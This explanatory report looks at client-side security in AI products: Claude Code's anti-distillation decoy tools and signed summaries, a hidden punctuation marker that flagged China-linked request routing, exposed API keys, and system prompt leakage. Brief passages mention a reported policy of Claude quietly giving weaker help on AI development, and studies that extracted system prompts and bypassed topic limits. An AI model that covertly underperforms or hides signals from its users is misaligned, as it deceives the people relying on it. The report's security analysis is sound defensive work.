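For the first two rows, the leak saved readers time, though less than it would have before AI sped up that work. It also exposed the comments, the layout and the staff-only code for the first time. Comments can be especially revealing because programmers use them to explain what they were trying to do. In the comment beside the request token's placeholder, for example, a programmer had explained that Anthropic's server verifies the token, which a reader of the client's instructions could only have guessed.

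It is less clear whether the decoy defence could be found without the source map. Savchenko lists it among the things the source map added, but the code that requests decoys had its own build setting. If Anthropic had that setting on for the public version, a careful reader could have found the code in the compressed file. If it was off, the build tool would have removed the code, and only the source map could have revealed it.

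### Decoy tools

A coding agent needs tools to do anything beyond writing text. With each request, Claude Code sends Claude a list of tool definitions, which give each tool's name, purpose and inputs. To read a file, Claude replies with the name of the file-reading tool and the file's location. Claude Code then runs the tool and sends back the contents.

Records of this process are valuable to a company that wants its own model to work as an agent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting millions of Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts, and said all three had targeted tool use, among other abilities. Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for copying without making the product worse for legitimate customers, a description that fits decoy tools.

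The client adds a flag to its request to ask the server for decoys. The server then invents plausible definitions of tools that don't exist and adds them to Claude's instructions. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* explains that the decoys are intended to make a rival's model, if trained on the recorded traffic, learn false tools and later try to use them. The flag was off by default, and Anthropic could turn it on or off remotely. It applied only to Claude Code's terminal program when connected directly to Anthropic.

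This explanation is incomplete. If the server adds the definition of a fake tool called `SearchArchive` after the request has left the user's machine, a recording made on the user's side contains only the original request and Claude's reply. The decoy therefore affects the recording only if it changes the reply, for instance because Claude tries to use the tool or mentions it.

If Claude asked for `SearchArchive` while working for an honest customer, Claude Code would also answer that no such tool exists, and Claude would have wasted a step. The decoys have to affect Claude's replies enough to harm someone copying Claude but not enough to annoy customers. Anthropic may have managed this, for example by telling Claude never to use the decoys, so that they would mainly mislead people who persuade Claude to reveal its instructions. The client's code doesn't show whether it did, because this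 would happen on the server.

*Security Deep Dive*, an analysis of the leaked code, argues that nobody can find the false definitions by studying the client, because the server generates them. This is true, but the client has to contain the real tools, so the false ones are not hard to identify. The flag's name also described its purpose in plain English and appeared in the traffic that copiers would record, so they could have noticed the defence whenever it was on, even without the leak.

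### Signed summaries

During long tasks in Claude Code, Claude often writes a few sentences between tool calls. It might explain that a test failed because a file was missing and that it will look for the file in another folder. This text is useful to someone trying to copy the model because it connects each action with a reason.

Under the second measure, the server holds back these sentences and sends the client a shorter summary with a signature attached. The client returns both with its next request, and the server uses the signature to restore the original text so Claude can continue from it. Anyone who records the traffic gets only the summary.

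An ordinary digital signature can't restore a different, longer message, so the "signature" here must either contain the original text in encrypted form or refer to a copy the server kept. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* describes the signatures as encrypted and tied to the customer's API key, the credential that identifies an account. If a customer changes accounts mid-session, the server rejects the old signatures and Claude Code has to discard the text they belong to.

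This design depends much less on secrecy than the decoys do. A copier who reads all of the client's code still won't have the original sentences, because the server never sends them in readable form. But users also see only the summary, so they may find it harder to notice when Claude has misunderstood something. In March, the measure existed only in the staff version of Claude Code, so it did not protect Claude's answers to the public.

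Summaries might not prevent distillation even if Anthropic used them everywhere. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) concludes that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct the model's approximate reasoning, because further training can make up for what is missing.

### What the leak cost the defence

A developer who studied the code on the day of the leak estimated that anyone serious about copying Claude would need about an hour with the source to find ways around these measures, and concluded that Anthropic's real protection was probably legal. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* assesses these measures as favourably as the request token, because the decisions happen on the server and Anthropic can change its defences after a leak without waiting for customers to install a new version.

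The pessimistic view of the decoys is more convincing. In the leaked design, the server creates them only when the client requests them, and the copier controls the client, which makes this weakness close to CWE-602. Disclosure also weakens decoys more than most defences, because false data does the most damage when the person collecting it has no reason to look for it, and every competent copier had a reason to look after March 31.

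Anthropic could repair much of this by letting the server choose who receives decoys. Anthropic already looks for signs of distillation that don't depend on trusting the client. One example in its February post is a prompt that looks harmless on its own but arrives in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If the server sent decoys to such accounts, reading the client's code would not reveal which accounts received them. Copiers would still know to check their data, but not whether it contained any decoys.

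Legal protection has its own weaknesses. By Anthropic's account, the companies it accused had already broken its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China, so another contractual prohibition would probably not deter them. A takedown notice can remove a public copy from an American website but not training data from a company's private servers. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes a bill that would require action to identify, punish and deter this kind of copying. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in April, but it was still a proposal in June.

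### Whether the decoys ever damaged a copy

There is no public evidence that the decoys affected a copied model. The leaked client doesn't show how often Anthropic turned them on, and a company that had trained on poisoned data would have little reason to announce it.

A controlled experiment could show whether decoys work. A researcher would record the same tasks with and without decoys, train one model on each set of recordings and compare how well the two models use tools. *DistillGuard* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for other defences. Its teacher model answers 10,000 prompts once, and each defence then alters those same answers by paraphrasing them, shortening them or occasionally replacing one with a wrong answer. Any difference between the resulting student models must therefore come mainly from the defence.

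Research on related methods partly supports the use of decoys. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) removed or altered the most influential sentences in a model's written reasoning and found that student models trained on the edited reasoning learned less. But it also reports that two earlier poisoning methods left visible traces in the text, which a copier could filter out or use a small language model to flag. Decoy tools seem likely to have the same problem, since a call to a nonexistent tool is conspicuous.

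The effect of the decoys also depends on how the copier works. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose describing attackers by how many queries they can make, how much data they have and how they use the API. In their case study, the same defence counted as effective against some assumed attackers but not others. Decoys might harm a copier who trains on unfiltered recordings of Claude Code sessions. But the campaigns described in Anthropic's February post relied on large numbers of specially written prompts, some sent through other companies' cloud platforms. Decoys that appeared only in Claude Code's direct connections would have missed at least part of that traffic.

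Anthropic has since reported progress against distillation using methods other than decoys. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new methods had reduced the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. The estimate covers the amount of data distillers obtained, not its quality, which decoys are meant to reduce.

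## The hidden marker in Claude Code's date line

For about three months in 2026, Claude Code could send Anthropic a hidden marker in the punctuation of a sentence about the date. The marker indicated whether a user's requests seemed to be going through a Chinese company or a reseller of Claude access, and whether the user's computer was set to a Chinese time zone. Anthropic did not tell users about it. Like the decoy tools, the marker was partly a defence against distillation and depended on code that users could read.

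Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Unlike encryption, which makes a message unreadable but leaves it in plain view, steganography conceals that the message exists.

### From March to July 2026

Anthropic says it launched the marker in March. The first public version known to contain it is 2.1.91, released on April 2, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, Schmalbach (2026) found an ordinary date sentence in 2.1.90 and the marker's code in 2.1.91. The March source leak involved version 2.1.88, which was slightly too early to reveal the marker. Anthropic didn't mention the marker in the release notes for 2.1.91.

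Two outside developers published the discovery on June 30. One, a Reddit user called LegitMichel777, was searching version 2.1.196 for a way to restore a disabled feature, according to Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* (2026). The other, a web developer known as Thereallo, was inspecting the program for privacy reasons. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team soon replied on X that Anthropic had already approved a change to remove the code, which "should be fully rolled back in tomorrow's release".

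The version that removed the marker was probably 2.1.198, but nobody seems to have published a check that would confirm this. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* names 2.1.197 instead, and China's vulnerability database implies the same by listing versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected. The dates fit 2.1.198 better. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026) dates the 2.1.197 package to June 29, the day before the discovery, and Anthropic announced the release on June 30. Version 2.1.198 followed on July 1, which matches Shihipar's promise. Anthropic's release notes for the two versions, *v2.1.197* and *v2.1.198*, don't mention the removal. Anthropic says it had long meant to remove the code, so it could have done so before anyone complained, but then Shihipar would have had little reason to promise a fix for the next day.

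### What the client checked

Claude Code normally sends requests straight to Anthropic, but users can set a different network address. Many companies use this setting to route requests through their own gateway, and Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* notes that Anthropic's documentation describes it for this purpose. Customers of unauthorised resellers use the same setting.

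If the user had not set a custom address, or had set it to Anthropic's own, the client wrote the usual date sentence and checked nothing else. Otherwise it compared the address with a list of 147 domains belonging to Chinese technology companies, AI developers and services that appeared to resell access to Claude. It also searched the address for 11 keywords associated with Chinese AI companies, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot". Finally, it checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the two named zones for mainland China. Singapore and Taipei keep the same time as Shanghai but have their own zone names, so they didn't match.

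The domain list covered more than known offenders. Its first entry was "cn", and the code that Thereallo (2026) published in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* matches any address ending in a listed domain. Every gateway under China's national domain therefore matched, whoever ran it.

Anthropic scrambled both lists, so a simple text search of the program would not find the company names. The program also contained the key to unscramble them, and Schmalbach calls the method "not serious encryption". Unlike the request token's function, this code was in Claude Code's JavaScript.

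### Eight sentences and three bits

Claude Code includes the date in the background information it sends to the model with each request. Several characters look like an apostrophe but are stored by computers as different numbers. The client chose one of four such characters for "Today's" to report what it had found about the address, and chose hyphens or slashes in the date to report the time zone.

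| Custom address | Other time zones | Shanghai or Urumqi |
|---|---|---|
| No match | `Today's date is 2026-06-30.` | `Today's date is 2026/06/30.` |
| Listed domain | `Today’s date is 2026-06-30.` | `Today’s date is 2026/06/30.` |
| AI company keyword | `Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30.` | `Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30.` |
| Both | `Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30.` | `Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30.` |

The date line can use any of four apostrophe characters and either of two separators, which makes 4 × 2 = 8 possible sentences. Eight possibilities can encode log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or the answers to three yes-or-no questions. These are whether the domain matched, whether a keyword matched, and whether the time zone was Chinese.

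Three bits can put a user in a category but can't identify them. Telling a million users apart takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Collecting more requests would not help, since the same computer with the same settings would produce the same three bits each time.

The first sentence in the table was also ambiguous. Claude Code sent it when a custom address matched nothing, and whenever a user connected directly to Anthropic, even from Shanghai. So although an unusual sentence was informative, this ordinary one did not show that the user was outside China or had no intermediary.

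### What only the client could see

Suppose a developer in Shanghai buys access from a reseller with a server in Singapore. Claude Code sends each request to the reseller, which forwards it to Anthropic under its own account. Anthropic's server receives a request from Singapore with a valid account. Only the developer's computer has both the Chinese time zone and the reseller's address, so Anthropic had to put the check there to get both.

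The market for resold access was large. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes "transfer stations" that buy access to Claude abroad and redistribute it to users in China. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites a report by the think tank ChinaTalk that some charged as little as 10% of the usual price. A reseller can also keep copies of the conversations it forwards, and another company could use them to train its own model.

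Anthropic hasn't explained why it put the result in the prompt instead of a separate, labelled field, which programs usually use to report information about themselves. It probably did so because a reseller can drop such a field without affecting its service, but has to forward the prompt for Claude to do the work. A reseller would also have had little reason to inspect the apostrophe in a sentence about the date.

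That advantage lasted only while resellers did not know about the marker. A reseller who knew could restore the ordinary sentence before forwarding the request, and the server could not detect the change. This was easier than forging the request token, because the reseller only had to send the same sentence as most honest customers. Someone could also add the marker to innocent requests to confuse Anthropic. After disclosure, the marker would mostly have caught people who had not heard about it.

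Kerckhoffs recommended secrets that their owner can easily replace. Here the secret was the marker's existence, and to replace it Anthropic would have had to hide a new signal elsewhere in a program that more people were now reading.

### The objections

Many developers objected to the concealment more than to the information collected. A coding agent can read a user's files, run commands and change code, so the user has to trust the company that makes it. Thereallo didn't consider the marker malicious but argued that hiding it "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Anthropic could have sent the information in a documented field and explained the policy in its release notes.

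A documented field would have been more honest, but resellers would have learned to remove it. As a compromise, Schmalbach suggests that a company tell users that prompts may include information about how requests are routed, without having to say where that information is. Such a notice would have alerted resellers and probably shortened the marker's useful life, but customers would have known what kind of data the program was sending. That trade-off seems reasonable for a company whose software has such wide access to its customers' machines.

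Penligent also distinguishes the marker from ordinary fraud detection. Users generally expect online services to look for fraud, for example by watching how often an account sends requests, and to keep their methods private. Those checks use information the service already receives, whereas the marker collected extra information from the user's computer and sent it in disguised form. A company's security staff could not decide whether to allow this because they did not know about it. It is also unclear whether Claude Code's documented option for turning off usage reporting affected the marker.

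Some legitimate users would have looked suspicious. A researcher might run a gateway for comparing models and put "deepseek" in its address, or an employee might take a laptop to Shanghai while still using the company's gateway. Thereallo thought the feature mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". No public case shows that Anthropic acted against anyone because of a mistaken marker. The harm would depend on whether the server treated the marker as proof or as one clue among many.

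Critics also said that skilled adversaries could easily avoid the check. Anyone who knew about it could, but almost three months passed before anybody described it publicly, so it may have caught capable resellers who hadn't looked for it. It was less suited to catching AI companies that collected Claude's answers with their own software, because they would never run the code that wrote the marker.

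### Anthropic's reply

Shihipar called the marker "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced "stronger mitigations" and had "actually been meaning to take this down for a while". Those mitigations may include keeping Claude's reasoning on the server.

This explanation fits the code. The domain list contains many apparent resellers, and the check had no effect on customers who connected directly. Skipping direct users in Shanghai would have made little sense if Anthropic had wanted to monitor everyone in China. But the reply doesn't address the main complaint, that Anthropic had hidden the check from its own customers. It also leaves open how many requests the marker flagged and whether Anthropic acted on them. A week after the discovery, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker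 was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted that the company had not published a detailed account.

### What others reproduced and what they only alleged

The evidence for the client's behaviour is strong. Besides the two original finders, the security researcher Adnane Khan examined versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196 and, according to Agentpedia, found the claims "verified true in every material particular". Schmalbach reproduced the function on his own machine and got the expected sentences for five combinations of address and time zone. Anthropic then confirmed the feature and its purpose.

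Much less is known about the server. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, so he does not claim that every intermediary passed the marker on. A request addressed to another company's model might never have reached Anthropic. Anthropic presumably read the markers that did arrive, since the feature would otherwise have no purpose, but outsiders have not seen the code that reads them.

An article on the Chinese site Huxiu, *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026), connects the marker with a wave of account bans in China at the end of June. The author had lost one of two paid accounts. The timing suggests a link, but Anthropic has other ways to detect users in China, and nobody has shown that the marker caused any particular ban. The article's claim that Anthropic broke European data protection law is an allegation, not a regulator's finding.

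The Chinese government's National Vulnerability Database went further on July 8, warning of a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to Anthropic without consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. A time zone gives a rough location, but the marker contained no name, account number or device number. The published code shows that Claude Code could put the user's email address near the date, though as a separate item in plain text. A backdoor usually means a hidden way into a system, and Penligent found no evidence that the marker let anyone run commands, copy files or steal passwords. LegitMichel777's word, "spyware", also overstates what the code did, and Schmalbach's "covert route fingerprinting" is more accurate.

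### The cost in trust

Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code from July 10. Its memo referred to "back-door risks", according to *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026). Anthropic lost little, because its rules already barred companies in China. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that when the Chinese government warned about the program and advised users to uninstall it, Anthropic replied that those users had never had permission to use it.

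The marker's negative effect among permitted customers matters more to Anthropic and is harder to measure. Opinion on Reddit was divided. Agentpedia reports that the most popular post about the marker received about 1,500 upvotes, but that only 73% of votes were positive. The top commenter dismissed the issue, arguing that ordinary software collects far more data.

The marker was also the second hidden safeguard to embarrass Anthropic that month. The first was a policy under which Claude could give less effective help with developing advanced AI models without telling the user, described in a Wired report that Willison (2026) links to. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make those safeguards visible. People who had heard about both cases had more reason to wonder what else Anthropic had not disclosed and to inspect the next version of Claude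 Code.

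## API keys and system prompts in AI apps

The request token, the decoy tools and the date marker all protected Anthropic's own service. Most AI apps come from smaller companies that rent a model from a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. These companies have to protect the key that gives them access to the model, and often also want to protect the instructions they give the model.

### One key for every customer

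An API key is a long string of characters that a program attaches to each request so that the provider knows which account to charge. The provider checks that the key is valid and bills its owner, no matter who sent the request.

If a small company puts its API key in a recipe app that contacts the model directly, every customer's copy contains the same key. Hiding the key only delays someone who has the program. Anyone who extracts it can use it in their own software, on any subject, or give it to other people.

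If an app contains the company's API key, every copy uses the same key, so the company can't cut off someone who steals it without also cutting off its customers. Replacing the key stops every installed copy from working until its owner updates it, and the new key can then be stolen from the update.

### The bill for a copied key

Suppose a provider charges hypothetical prices of $3 per million words the model reads and $15 per million words it writes. For a typical question, the model reads 1,000 words, including the company's instructions, and writes 200, so the question costs $0.003 + $0.003 = $0.006. If 1,000 customers each ask ten questions a day, the company pays $60 a day.

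Now someone copies the key and runs a program that sends 20 such questions a second. That makes 1,728,000 questions a day, which cost $10,368. If the company notices only when the monthly bill arrives, it owes more than $300,000.

In a safer design, the key stays on the company's server, which forwards questions to the provider and is called a proxy. Customers sign in, and the server limits each account to 20 questions a day. It also limits questions and answers to the lengths in the example, so one account can cost at most $0.12 a day.

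| Design | Attacker's questions per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the app, no limit | 1,728,000 | $10,368 |
| Key on the server, one account | 20 | $0.12 |
| Key on the server, 100 accounts | 2,000 | $12 |

An attacker would need 86,400 accounts to run up the original bill. The limit on the length of each question matters as much as the limit on the number of questions, because someone could otherwise send 20 questions of 500,000 words each, which would cost $30 to read. The company can also cap its total spending, but an attacker who reaches that cap also shuts out paying customers.

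Real bills have been higher than the invented one. The accounting firm KPMG describes a three-person team in Mexico that usually paid Google $180 a month. After somebody stole its key, it was charged more than $82,000 in 48 hours. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. Thieves get credentials in many ways, so embedded keys explain only some of these losses. KPMG also describes a smaller loss that clearly involved an embedded key, in which a developer who had left a key in a mobile app saw costs rise from about six cents a day to over $120.

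Providers' billing practices make the damage worse. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, many providers set no limit on account usage and bill for it later. A thief can also resell access through the same kind of "transfer station" that Anthropic's date marker was meant to detect.

### Keys found in apps and web pages

In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) searched 2,950 Android apps whose descriptions suggested that they used a language model. Their software decompiled each app, looked for the network addresses and key formats of AI providers, and tested whether the keys worked. It found usable keys in the code of 65 apps. It then ran apps and watched their network traffic, which exposed keys in 13 more. A developer can keep a key out of the readable code by scrambling it or by sending it to the app later, but the key still reaches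 the user's phone.

The true number is probably higher, because the software often failed to find the screen where an app used its model. Some developers were following sample code that put the key in the app. This code came with a toolkit called Tappa, which was used to build 22 of the 65 apps, all of them keyboards. The key also gave access to a language model, apparently without the developers' knowledge.

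Keeping the key on a server does not help much if the limits stay in the app. In a separate manual study of 181 apps, Ibrahim and colleagues found 68 that limited the length of a question, but only five of them checked it on the server. Another six apps showed free users part of an answer and charged for the rest, but the server had already sent the whole answer to the phone. Both flaws are ordinary cases of CWE-602 (client-side enforcement of server-side security).

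In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched for keys to 14 services on the front pages of about 10 million websites. The pages had been recorded in September 2025, along with all the scripts they loaded. The researchers tested the keys by sending each service a harmless request, and found 1,748 that worked, including 181 for OpenAI on 256 sites. This is also an undercount, since they examined only front pages and a small selection of services.

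Many of these developers kept the key in a separate settings file and referred to it by name instead of typing it into their page, which is normally good practice. But when a build tool prepares a website for release, it can replace a name with its value. Anthropic used this kind of substitution to remove staff-only code from Claude Code. On these websites, the substitution copied the key into a public file, so a programmer who checked only the original source would have missed it.

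On average, the exposed keys had been public for 12 months. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners, and within two weeks the number of OpenAI exposures fell from 153 to 44. But removing a key from a page does not disable it, so anyone who copied it earlier or finds it in a web archive can still use it. Across all services, about half of the exposures disappeared in those two weeks, but owners cancelled only 26% of the keys. One owner replied that the company had scrambled its keys mainly to hide them from scanning tools, and asked which of its two methods the researchers had gotten past.

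### Google's keys become secrets

Nine of the replies to Demir and colleagues defended a key as safe to publish. Some keys are safe, but that can change, as it did for Google's customers.

For more than a decade, Google told developers that the API keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret. Leon quotes this advice in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, published by the company Truffle Security in February 2026. The security checklist for Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, explicitly said the keys were not secret, and the Maps instructions told developers to paste the key into their web page. The advice was reasonable because the key identified which customer's project to charge for a map and gave no access to private data.

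Google then released an API for Gemini, its family of AI models, that accepted keys of the same kind. For example, a shop might have put a Maps key on its contact page in 2022. Three years later, an employee turns on Gemini in the same Google project. If nobody has restricted the key to Maps, it now works for Gemini too, even though nobody has edited the page and Google has not warned the shop. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the shop's expense and read files that the shop has uploaded to Gemini.

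Leon searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. The owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

Truffle Security reported the problem on November 21, 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on December 2 and asked for the full list of 2,863 keys. By December 12, it had begun blocking exposed keys from accessing Gemini. Truffle Security makes a scanner for leaked keys and benefits from alarm about them, but Google's response supports its findings.

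PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* argues that the developers made no mistake, because Google changed the rules without telling anyone. Most of the blame does seem to belong to Google. It could answer that developers could always restrict a key to one service, and that its website warned about unauthorised use of unrestricted keys. But new keys were unrestricted by default, and a warning about misuse of a map did little to prepare developers for the risk of someone reading their files.

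The full repair took longer. Google announced that the Gemini API had stopped accepting unrestricted keys on June 19, 2026. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) says this resolved the main flaw, though by then developers had reported bills of up to $1 million. Google also planned to stop accepting all older "standard" keys for Gemini in September. The replacement keys are tied to a specific account and work only for Gemini by default. Google now tells developers to treat a Gemini key "like a password" and never to put one in a web page or mobile app.

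A security review before release could not have caught this problem, because the shop's page contained no secret when it was published. Whether a string needs to be secret depends on what servers accept it for, and the servers' owner can change that years after the string is published. The shop can't then recall the copies. But Google could fix the flaw without anyone editing a web page, by having its servers refuse the old keys for Gemini and still accept them for maps.

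A provider can avoid the problem by issuing separate keys for public and private use. The payment company Stripe gives its publishable and secret keys different prefixes, so a program can tell them apart. Even so, one company told Demir and colleagues that its customers had pasted secret Stripe keys into a box meant for publishable ones. The company said it had since added a check that rejects secret keys.

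### Keys that expire within minutes

A proxy delays every message slightly, which is awkward in a spoken conversation. Google and OpenAI therefore let voice apps connect directly to the model with a temporary key that the app company's server requests for one user. Unlike Claude Code's request token, this key isn't designed to show which program sent it.

In the procedure described in Google's *Ephemeral tokens*, the user signs in to the app company's server, which holds the permanent key. The server asks Google for a token and passes it to the app. By default, the app has one minute to start a single session with the token and can send messages for 30 minutes. The company can also specify the model and other settings in the token, and Google's servers then enforce them.

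Google accepts that users can extract these tokens, as they can any other key in an app. A stolen token is less useful than a stolen permanent key because it can start only one session, while a permanent key works on any device until somebody cancels it.

The company's server still has to sign users in and limit how many tokens each account receives. Each token lasts 30 minutes, so a limit of three a day would give an account at most 90 minutes a day with the model. If the server gave a token to anyone who asked, anyone could keep using the model by requesting a new token every half hour. Google warns that the tokens "will only be as secure as your backend authentication method", meaning the company's own sign-in system.

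OpenAI's temporary keys are looser. According to OpenAI's *Create client secret*, one key can start several sessions before it expires, and a session can continue after that. The company behind the app can attach default settings to the key, but these don't enforce limits because the app can override them. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, describes an alternative it calls more secure, in which the company's server sets up the connection and the browser never receives the temporary key.

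### Rules written in a system prompt

App companies also try to protect the system prompt. The recipe app's prompt might include instructions to discuss only cooking, keep answers short and never recommend a rival's products.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included leaked system prompts in its 2025 list for language models. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises companies not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it to enforce security. Even without the exact wording, people can work out most of the rules by using the app and seeing what the model refuses to do.

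Ibrahim and colleagues' measurements support the first part of this advice. In their manual study, 24 apps added the system prompt on the phone, and the researchers recovered it from 22 of them. The other two ran their models on the phone. In another 58 cases, a server added the prompt, and the researchers still got the model to reveal it in 34, more than half. Adding the prompt on the server therefore helped keep it secret, and it also stopped users from deleting the prompt before it reached the model. Newer models may be less likely to reveal their prompts.

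Some of these prompts were embarrassing, such as two that instructed the model to claim to be a more advanced version than it was. One of them identified the model as GPT-4, although the app's request specified the cheaper GPT-3.5. Other companies have better reasons to keep a prompt private, such as preventing competitors from copying their work. OWASP's advice still allows this, as long as nothing important depends on the prompt's secrecy.

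OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot's prompt says that a customer may transfer at most $5,000 a day. If the limit exists only in the prompt, the model will usually follow it, but a customer who persuades the model to request a $6,000 transfer will get it, because the payment system has no limit of its own. Learning the number from a leaked prompt makes this slightly easier, but the bank would have the same weakness if the prompt stayed private.

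The bank should put the limit in the payment system, which can add up the day's transfers and refuse any that would exceed $5,000. The model can still mention the limit so that customers don't waste time requesting transfers that would be refused. The bank could then publish the whole prompt without putting any money at risk.

Passwords and keys do not belong in a prompt. If a bank's chatbot needs to look up an account balance, the model can send a request to the bank's server, which can supply the database password itself. The model never receives the password, so no customer can get the chatbot to reveal it. The server should also take the customer's identity from the sign-in system, not from what the customer tells the chatbot. OWASP adds that a company should use separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access and give each agent only the permissions it needs.

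Some rules are hard to move out of the prompt. A payment system can compare two numbers, but no simple program can decide whether a question is really about cooking. OWASP recommends using a separate system to inspect the model's answers, which is more reliable than the prompt alone but can still make mistakes. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 46 apps restricted their models to certain topics, and the researchers got around the restriction in 28 of them.

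Such a failure would cost the recipe company at most 12 cents a day per customer, because a customer who gets the app to write computer code can still ask only 20 questions a day.

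## Models and safety filters stored on users' devices

The recipe company could avoid both the exposed key and the bill by running a small model in its app on each customer's phone. Every customer would then have a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who extracts the weights can run the model without the company's server, alter it or pass it on. Companies also put filters on users' devices to check what a model produces or what a user stores, and users can study those too.

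### Why companies put models on phones and laptops

Privacy is the best argument for running a model on the user's device. A phone can summarise a message or recognise a face without sending the message or photo to anyone. The user doesn't have to wait for the network and can get an answer offline, and the company doesn't pay for a server to do the work. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives privacy, shorter delays and lower cost as the reasons for running language models on phones.

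Some of the saving comes from using the user's disk space. In May 2026, Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed computer scientist Alexander Hanff's complaint that Google's Chrome browser was putting a 4 GB file on people's computers without asking. The file contained the weights of Gemini Nano, a small language model. Google replied that the model "powers important security capabilities like scam detection" without sending data to the cloud, and that in February it had begun letting users remove it in Chrome's settings. In August, Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*, reported that a computer needs about 20 GB of free space before Chrome will install its models.

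A device's memory limits the size of the models it can run. At one byte per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 8 GB, and ordinary smartphones have at most 24 GB of memory, shared by everything they run. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome estimates the speed of a computer's graphics processor to choose which version of Gemini Nano to download, such as one with 4 billion or 2 billion weights. Apple said in 2024 that its on-device language model had about 3 billion weights, and a year later it gave other companies' apps direct access to the model (Apple, 2025). Newer models can require newer hardware. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, counted only seven phones that supported Gemini Nano 4 in August. The most capable models are far too large for a phone, so companies that store models on users' devices mostly expose their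 smaller ones.

### Why an encrypted model has to be decrypted

A company can encrypt the model file before shipping it. This protects the file in storage, but not while the model runs.

Running a model consists mostly of multiplying inputs by weights. If a weight is 0.8 and the input is 5, the result should be 4. Encryption replaces 0.8 with a random-looking number such as 7,311, and multiplying 5 by 7,311 gives 36,555, which is useless to the app. The app therefore has to decrypt 7,311 back into 0.8 before the processor can use it.

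The file contains *c* = Enc(*k*, *W*), where *W* is the table of weights and *k* is the key. The device computes *W* = Dec(*k*, *c*) and then multiplies the input *X* by *W*. It therefore needs the key, which is the embedded-key problem again. But someone who controls the phone may not need to find the key, because the decrypted weights are in the phone's memory while the model is running. Cryptographers have methods for computing directly on encrypted data, but they are much slower.

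### Models in 46,753 Android apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of how well apps protect their models. The researchers collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained models. Most of these models recognised faces, read text from photos of identity cards, or checked that a camera was pointing at a live person and not a photograph, and none were language models.

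To tell whether a file was encrypted, the researchers calculated its entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes with value *i*. Entropy measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values, and it reaches its maximum of 8 bits when all are equally common (*p*ᵢ = 1/256). Encrypted models came very close to 8, while unencrypted ones typically fell between 3.5 and 7.5. Compressed files also have high entropy, so the researchers excluded them by checking the file type.

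| App store | Apps collected | Apps with models | Share of those that encrypted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |
| All three | 46,753 | 1,468 | 59% |

The other 602 apps (41%) shipped their models unencrypted. Anyone could get these models by downloading the app and unpacking it. The Chinese apps did better partly because many of them bought models from specialist companies such as SenseTime, whose software includes encryption.

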